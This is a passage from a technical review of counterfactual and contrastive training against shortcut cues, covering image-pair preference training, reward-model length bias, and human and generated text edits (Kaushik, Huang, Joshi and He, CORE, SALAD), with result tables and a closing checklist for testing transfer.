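The choice of second image determines what the model has to notice. The simplest choice is an altered copy of the first. Luo and colleagues' method, Image-DPO, blurs the image, pixelates it or edits its content, but keeps the question and answer the same. The model generates the training questions itself, and image generators supply new pictures.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Image-DPO raised accuracy on ViLP's unexpected answers from 29.67% to 34.17%. Ordinary DPO reached 31.34% with varied answers and 31% with damaged images, so exposure to damaged images doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy on the expected answers also rose, from 71.33% to 75.00%, which would not happen if the model had only changed its default answer.

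Cambrian-8B's accuracy rose more, from 8.67% to 20.83%, but this gain is harder to interpret. The model often failed to answer in one word as instructed, and its original accuracy would have been 47.92% if its correct longer answers had counted. Image-DPO may have mainly trained it to follow the format. On NaturalBench's strictest score, which requires correct answers to all the questions about a pair of images, the three models that Luo and colleagues trained gained 0.6 to 2.4 points.

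The model can reject a damaged image because it looks damaged, without checking whether it fits the answer. Wu and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods. A blurred green banana is still green, so lowering the probability of "green" for it teaches the model little about colour. The model can also reject images that are too different from the original without checking whether they fit the answer. In mDPO, random images gave an MMHalBench score of 2.81, compared with 2.96 for small random crops of the original. *PEA-DPO* (2026) reports that blacking out the whole image worked poorly and that removing the content needed for the answer worked best.

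Removing the evidence only shows the model that "green" is no longer supported, as with the masked images earlier, whereas a true counterpart supports a different answer. For S-VCO, Wu and colleagues filtered existing edited pairs with two image encoders. They kept a pair only if its similarity was above 0.7 for an encoder trained on captions and below 0.5 for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Such pairs show roughly the same kind of scene but differ in visible details. Without this filter and the caption rewriting, the average gain dropped from 8.59% to 6.83%.

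Real counterparts are the better choice when editing is unreliable. Slides with billions of pixels are too large to edit faithfully, so the Pair-DPO method in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* uses a second real slide. That slide is verified to have the opposite finding, because the most similar slide in a collection may well have the same diagnosis. Another option is to use several rejected images per example. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects a varied set of rejected images and reports consistent gains on five benchmarks over methods that use only one. For a skewed question, variety helps only if the set includes a close counterpart.

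### What it costs to weaken a prior

Priors are useful for most questions, so training against them can lower general accuracy. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-VL-8B. A post-hoc penalty lowers the probability of answers the model would give without the image. NaPO, a form of preference training, favours answers based on the image over answers based on the prior. Their own method, MAPS, uses no images. It finds the model's strongest expectations and fine-tunes the model on sentences about rare but real exceptions to them.

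| Training | Prior adherence rate | Accuracy on ViSiP-Bench | MMMU-Pro | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Post-hoc penalty | 32.1 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| NaPO | 37.1 | 57.3 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| MAPS | 35.1 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

The last three columns show scores on general tests of reasoning and vision. The penalty reduced adherence the most but lowered these scores by 14 to 18 points. NaPO lowered them by 4 to 6 points, and MAPS changed them by less than 2.

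The comparison needs some care because the adherence rate depends on the answers each trained model gives without the image, and the penalty changed those answers. The number of questions the model got right with no image rose from 147 to 385, which suggests that its guesses had become more random. MAPS trains on exceptions to common expectations, which the benchmark also tests. Ma and colleagues kept the training sentences separate from the test items, but the same language model wrote both. The table doesn't include image comparisons with true counterparts, so the results offer little evidence about them. The results do show that a drop in adherence is not enough to recommend a method, and that the evaluation should include general tests.

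### Rewordings of medical questions

*Knowing or Guessing?*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, combines contrastive training with text generation for medical questions. Its dataset, RoMed, has 144,000 questions about scans and tissue images, with rewordings at the word, sentence and meaning levels. Several language models wrote the rewordings, and GPT-4o checked that each one still required the same medical knowledge.

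The training weights two losses equally. The consistency loss is the ordinary loss for writing the correct answer, applied to the original question and three rewordings. The contrastive loss is an InfoNCE loss on the model's averaged internal vectors, with the rewordings as positives and the other questions in the batch as negatives.

The table gives accuracy on RoMed's yes/no questions for LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. Each column covers questions derived from one existing dataset.

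| Training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.9 | 71.9 | 64.1 |
| Consistency loss | 65.0 | 73.5 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive loss | 74.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |

Training on the rewordings with the ordinary loss gained only about 1 point, and adding the contrastive loss gained another 9 to 18. Accuracy on the original yes/no questions also rose, by 8.4 points on VQA-RAD, 2.0 on SLAKE and 0.3 on PathVQA. Jiang and colleagues say consistency improved by 50%, but their two measures of how much the answers vary fell by only 9% to 29%.

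These are large gains on reworded questions, but the study doesn't test the shortcut from skewed answers. The negatives were the other questions in the batch, and the batch size was only 2, so the loss rarely compared the same question on two scans with different findings. The obvious next experiment is to add such pairs as negatives and measure paired accuracy.

### Reward models and the length of an answer

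A reward model gives a written answer a numerical grade, and developers use these grades to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, usually with the loss $-\log\sigma(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$, where $R$ is the grade. Length and formatting are common surface cues. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of the pairs, a reward model that uses only length can reach a loss of 0.50 by grading the longer answer 1.39 higher. A model trained on those grades learns to write long answers.

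Two kinds of pairs can counter this. In the first, the answers have the same length and format but differ in quality. Length then doesn't affect the difference between their grades, so the model has to learn about quality, but it keeps its existing preference for length. In the second, the answers are equally good but differ in length, and the pair is labeled a tie. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible orders. It is 0.92 when the longer answer's grade is 1.39 higher and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the grades are equal, so training on these pairs reduces the preference for length.

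*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on both kinds. This resembles the caption training of Kamath and colleagues, in which some altered captions are wrong and others remain right. Developers can also correct for the prior. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that adjusts DPO rewards for answer length. This needs no new pairs but corrects only for the cue that the developer measures.

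Ties need careful checking, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Repeating a point adds length without improving an answer, but adding a missing step to a proof improves it. Labelling the proofs with and without that step as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore quality along with length.

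## When the gains carry over to other data

Most of the shifted tests described so far come from the same source as the training data. VQA-CP, for example, inverts the answer priors but keeps the original dataset's photographs and questions. Developers usually care about data that other people collected in other ways, where the old cue may be absent and new ones present. The clearest evidence comes from text, because people can rewrite a passage until its label changes, and the same tasks have many independent test sets. Most of these experiments train with an ordinary loss, so they test the effect of the rewritten passages more than that of the contrastive comparison.

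### Reviews and sentences edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label (positive or negative) applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, hinted at sarcasm or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. A negative review of a horror film became a positive one, so the word "horror", which simple classifiers had learned to treat as negative, no longer predicted the label. The rewriting produced 1,707 pairs of reviews for training and 488 for testing.

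In the same study, workers edited SNLI, the three-label dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They changed either sentence to fit each of the other two labels, and a second group checked the results. About 1,670 original examples yielded 6,664 edited ones for training. Each edit took four or five minutes and cost $0.65.

The table shows accuracy on the reviews and on three outside datasets. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network without pretraining, and BERT is a pretrained language model. Each model trained on about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited.

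| Training | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, with edits | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on the three outside datasets, and the edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. These results are more convincing than those on edited reviews, where BERT might have relied on traces of the editing, since it distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The gains were much smaller for BERT (4 to 5 points) than for the Bi-LSTM (8 to 17).

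On SNLI, BERT trained on 8,300 examples including the edits scored 73.5% on original test examples and 67.1% on edited ones. With 8,300 unedited examples, it scored 77.8% and 55.4%. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, which is to guess the label from the second sentence alone. A model given only that sentence scored 60.2% on the original test after training on unedited data and 44.0% after training with the edits. Always giving the most common label scores 34.7%. But the study did not test the inference models on outside data.

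### No advantage over ordinary examples of inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. They compared training on the 8,300 examples that include the edits, on five random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI examples each, and on the 1,700 originals alone. For the outside test they used MultiNLI, which takes its sentences from ten kinds of text, whereas SNLI uses descriptions of scenes.

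Models trained on the edited set did better on MultiNLI than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than models trained on unedited sets of the same size. One reason may be that an edit reuses most of the original's words. The edited set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size.

On one diagnostic test, models trained with the edits did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each example, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation words and the label "contradiction".

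### When an edit is cheaper than a new example

Edited examples can be worthwhile even if each is no better than a new example, as long as they cost less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, measured this on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. Workers changed up to four words of a question to flip its answer, and other workers checked the results. Each original question and its edits form a cluster.

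Let $r$ be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. A cluster of one new question and three edits then costs as much as $1+3r$ new questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question and put the usual price of a new one at $0.60, so $r$ is about a third. A budget for 1,500 new questions would therefore buy roughly 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. They estimate that at that price, edited data makes training about 10% more effective on questions edited by experts and 5% more effective on MultiRC, an outside dataset. They found a benefit whenever $r$ was 0.6 or less. When an edit cost as much as a new question, so that each training set had 3,700 questions, cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests.

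Researchers disagree about how much human edits cost. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, which would put $r$ near 1. Generated edits, such as the image pairs of Sun and colleagues, are now so cheap that quality and variety are more likely than cost to limit their use.

In an appendix, Khashabi and colleagues compare RoBERTa models trained on the full datasets. The original training set has about 9,400 questions and the clustered one about 9,700, so the first two rows compare models trained on nearly the same number of questions.

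| Training data | Original BoolQ | Edited by crowd workers | Edited by experts | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Clusters with edits | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

The clusters raised accuracy by almost 10 points on edits made by the same process, but not on the experts' edits. They also raised accuracy on MultiRC, but lowered it by 7.5 points on the original questions. The expert-edited and MultiRC tests have only 339 and 260 questions, so each score has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points. Training on both sets gave the best results on every test except the original one, but it used twice as much data.

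### A feature that the edits never touch

An edit can also teach a model to ignore something useful. An example adapted from Joshi and He, whose analysis follows, pairs the sentence "Two children are eating pizza" with three statements. Each feature is +1 if the statement matches the sentence and −1 if it doesn't.

| Statement | Verb, $x_1$ | Number, $x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children are eating. | +1 | +1 | follows |
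| Two children are drinking. | −1 | +1 | contradicts |
| Three children are eating. | +1 | −1 | contradicts |

Suppose a model scores "follows" as $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, plus a constant, and every editor changes the verb. Each training pair then consists of the first two statements. The two members differ by 2 on the verb and by 0 on the number, so a loss that compares their scores is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(x')\big) = -\log\sigma(2w_1)$$

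The weight $w_2$ does not appear in the loss, so training does not push the model to use the number. If $w_2$ starts at zero, it stays there. The model then gives the first and third statements the same score however well it has learned verbs, and its paired accuracy on edits of the number is zero. If pretraining has given $w_2$ a useful value, weight decay will gradually shrink it. Ordinary cross-entropy on these pairs doesn't help either, because the number matches in both members of each pair while their labels are opposite.

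Counterparts remove a surface cue by the same mechanism. If $x_2$ recorded a misleading word that both statements shared, the loss would be identical. The model can learn from the pair what is enough to change the answer, but not whether an unchanged feature is a false cue or a useful one.

A few edits of the other kind are enough to restore the signal. If one pair in ten changes the number instead of the verb, the average loss becomes

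$$L = -0.9\log\sigma(2w_1) - 0.1\log\sigma(2w_2)$$

The push on $w_2$ is weaker at first, but nothing opposes it. The same problem occurs with images. Whether a banana is ripe depends on its colour and its brown spots, and if a developer only repaints bananas, the new examples don't train the model to use the spots.

### The linear model of Joshi and He

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem in a linear model with two groups of features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The useful features $x_r$ relate to the label in the same way in all data, but how the false features $x_s$ relate to it can change in new data. In the training data, both groups follow normal distributions, with means $y\mu_r$ and $y\mu_s$. A linear model fitted to these data by least squares uses both groups, because nothing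 in the data distinguishes the useful features from the false ones.

A complete edit moves the useful features by $-2y\mu_r$, to the average of the opposite class, and leaves the false features $x_s$ unchanged. In the original and edited data together, $x_s$ has no relation to the label, so the fitted model gives it zero weight, as the editors intend. But if the useful features consist of two parts, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and the edits move only $x_{r1}$, then $x_{r2}$ has no relation to the label either, and the model gives it zero weight too.

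Such partial edits can do more harm than good if they cover too little of the useful signal. Joshi and He measure a model's error as its average squared difference from the ideal model, on test data where $x_s$ is pure noise. They set all variances and the lengths of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ to 1, so that $t = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ is the share of the useful signal that the edits cover. They prove that partial edits are worse than no edits if $t$ is below about 0.767.

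That threshold seems too high. Calculated from the same definitions, the error is 1/6 without edits and

$$\frac{1-t}{2(1+t)}$$

with partial edits, which puts the break-even point at $t = 0.5$. The conclusion survives the correction. If the edits cover a quarter of the useful signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a model that never saw an edit.

### Edits of one kind tested on another

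To see whether real edits behave this way, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by whether they replaced single words, replaced phrases, inserted words, deleted words, changed a number word or changed a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The columns show accuracy on test examples with each kind of edit, averaged over five seeds.

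| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Number | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on that kind of edit by 4.5 points but lowered it on all five other kinds. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Gains from training on replaced phrases carried over better to other kinds of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many of the same changes.

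The results were milder on BoolQ, where Joshi and He replaced only 683 of 9,427 training questions with edited ones. Training on questions with single words replaced improved accuracy on every other kind of edit they tested, including a gain of almost 10 points on number words. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on edits that replaced words and phrases. The large share of unedited questions may have kept the model using features that the edits didn't change, which is a reason to keep plenty of unedited data in the training set.

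Accuracy on outside data also depended on the variety of edits. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added more kinds of edits. Adding more edits from the same source helped less. The edited data beat unedited data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because further edits introduced few new kinds of change.

The stronger model also benefited less. On MultiNLI, training with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, the stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. This may explain part of the disagreement between the early studies, since Kaushik and colleagues used BERT and simpler models while Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa. But the tasks also differed, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation.

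### How edits strengthened a false cue

Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Inserting "not" or "no" is an easy way to make a statement contradict a sentence. In the original SNLI sample, most statements with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits increased that share. Accuracy on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions was lower after training with edits (55.7%) than after training on unedited data (63.3%).

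The edits strengthened a second cue in the same way. Statements that repeat nearly all the words of the first sentence usually follow from it, and this was true even more often after editing. Minimal edits balance the features that editors leave alone, but the editors' habits can strengthen existing false cues or create new ones, as MUTANT's negated questions did for yes/no answers.

### Searching for more varied edits

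In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to break these habits by giving the editor material from other texts. A search model trained on the hand-edited pairs searches about 8 million review sentences for ones that resemble the original but have the opposite label. The language model GPT-3 then rewrites the original using words from the results. For example, GPT-3 alone would change "bad" to "good", but a search might supply "spectacular".

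The next table shows results for DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, trained on the IMDb reviews plus 1,700 extra examples from different sources. The Twitter, SST-2 (short film-review excerpts) and Yelp columns give results on outside data.

| Extra examples | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Hand-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary Amazon reviews | 91.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
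| Hand-made edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits, no search | 91.1 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| CORE | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

CORE gained 3.7 points on average over the three outside sets and kept its accuracy on IMDb. Training on the hand-made edits gave the best results on the hand-edited test but did worse than CORE on all three outside sets. A developer who had tested only on edits from the same workers would have chosen the hand-made edits, despite their weaker results on outside data.

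On natural language inference, CORE helped most where a known shortcut fails. HANS tests models on sentence pairs that share most of their words, so a model that relies on word overlap does badly. Adding about 9,500 CORE edits to the MultiNLI training data raised accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 72.6%. GPT-3 edits made without CORE's trained search lowered it to 64.4%, and replacing that search with a plain keyword search lowered it to 60.5%. GPT-3 without the search used negation in 1,400 of its edits, twice as often as CORE. On SNLI, an ordinary test set from outside the training data, CORE gained only half a point.

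Dixit and colleagues attribute CORE's success to variety, but when they checked 100 examples for each task, they found that 40% to 41% had the wrong label. Gains despite this much noise suggest that the variety is valuable. However, the noise itself could also explain the gains, because noisy labels can keep a model from overfitting, as irrelevant image regions did in experiments by Shrestha and colleagues. Training on the same edits with shuffled labels would help separate the two explanations.

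In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed larger changes to the text to get more varied examples. They report gains in sentiment classification on both in-domain and out-of-domain data, and better results than hand-made edits in some settings.

### Generated edits with a contrastive loss

The approach closest to the losses discussed earlier is that of Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*. The anchor is an original text, the positive is a copy with some unimportant words masked, and the negative is a version that GPT-4o-mini has rewritten to change the label. If $d$ is the distance between two representations, the triplet loss is

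$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(x,x^+) - d(x,x^-) + m\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. Training combines it with cross-entropy. The table shows RoBERTa-large, with averages over four outside datasets for reviews and two difficult parts of MultiNLI for inference. Random word changes means replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping words without changing the label.

| Training | Reviews, original | Reviews, outside | Inference, original | Inference, edited | Inference, outside |
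|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 94.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| Random word changes | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Hand-made edits | 93.2 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| SALAD | 93.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 80.9 | 74.5 |

SALAD had the best results on outside data for both tasks. But random word changes, which don't use counterparts, produced almost three quarters of its gain on outside reviews and did better there than the hand-made edits. Much of the improvement on reviews may therefore come from more varied training text of any kind. On the inference task, SALAD gained 11 points on edited examples but less than 1 on outside data, where the hand-made edits again lowered accuracy.

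When Bae and colleagues added similar GPT-written edits as ordinary training examples, without positives or a contrastive loss, accuracy on outside data was 89.6% for reviews and 68.8% for inference. Together, the positives and the loss added 2.6 points for reviews and 5.7 for inference. No run used the positives without the loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much the loss contributed by itself.

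Results on detecting sexist statements show how much a test on edited statements can overstate the benefit. Training on hand-made edits raised accuracy on edited statements from 49.2% to 91.8%, but only from 81.0% to 83.1% on an outside dataset. SALAD scored 88.5% on the edited statements and 83.4% on the outside dataset.

Edits generated by newer language models are still not dependable. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) generated edits with three language models in six languages and found that adding them to the training data did not reliably improve accuracy or robustness. The most common error was copying parts of the original. The edits in English, German and Spanish followed very similar patterns, so translating the task adds less variety than one might hope. *Macro* (2026) trained a model to write better edits, which improved accuracy on two multilingual datasets, while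 edits from a rival method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Those tests used in-domain data, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to other data.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fairly small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), researchers have paid limited attention to fine-tuning large language models on edited examples.

### Changing the cue and keeping the label

A developer who knows the cue can avoid incomplete edits of the useful features by editing only the cue. The edited copies keep their original labels, like the hard positives in caption training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses such copies without retraining the model. For each input, an editor makes one copy for every value of the cue, and the method averages the model's predictions over the copies.

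In one test, six language models learned to tell attorneys' biographies from paralegals', with gender as a cue that matched the occupation 95% of the time. When Matton and colleagues reversed this relation, the models' average AUC fell to 0.27 (chance is 0.5) because they ranked people by gender. Their method raised it to 0.93, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged solutions to mathematical problems, with a user's stated opinion as the cue. The method raised the AUC from 0.06 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for balanced training. When the fine-tuning covered only the labels and not the input text, the method raised the AUC from 0.08 to 0.68, but balanced training reached 0.79.

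This works only for a cue that the developer can name and edit, and each prediction requires several runs of the model. The tests changed only the relation between that cue and the label, so they don't show how well the method works on text from another source. Counterparts that change the label can weaken even cues nobody has identified, if the edits cover enough of the useful features.

### Checks before relying on transfer

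A developer can test the main conditions for transfer with a modest amount of extra data:

1. Sort the edits by kind and leave one kind out of training. If accuracy on it falls below that of a model trained on equally many unedited examples, the edits are too narrow. Adding a few examples of the missing kind is likely to help more than adding many of the kinds already present.
2. Check that the cue stays fixed within each pair and that the edits haven't created a new one. Tabulate the labels for the words or image features that editors add most often, before and after editing. "Not" should predict the label no better afterwards.
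3. Test on counterparts from a different process, such as other editors with other instructions, or natural pairs that nobody edited. Include at least one ordinary outside dataset too, since a large gain on edited examples can come with a very small one elsewhere.
4. Compare in-domain accuracy with that of a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. It should not fall by more than the variation between seeds. BERT lost 1.7 points on reviews and 4.3 on inference in the experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, and a drop of that size can mean that the model has stopped using something useful.
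5. Train one more model on unedited data that costs as much as the edits, and another with random changes that keep the label. If either does as well on the outside data, the counterparts are not the reason for the gain.
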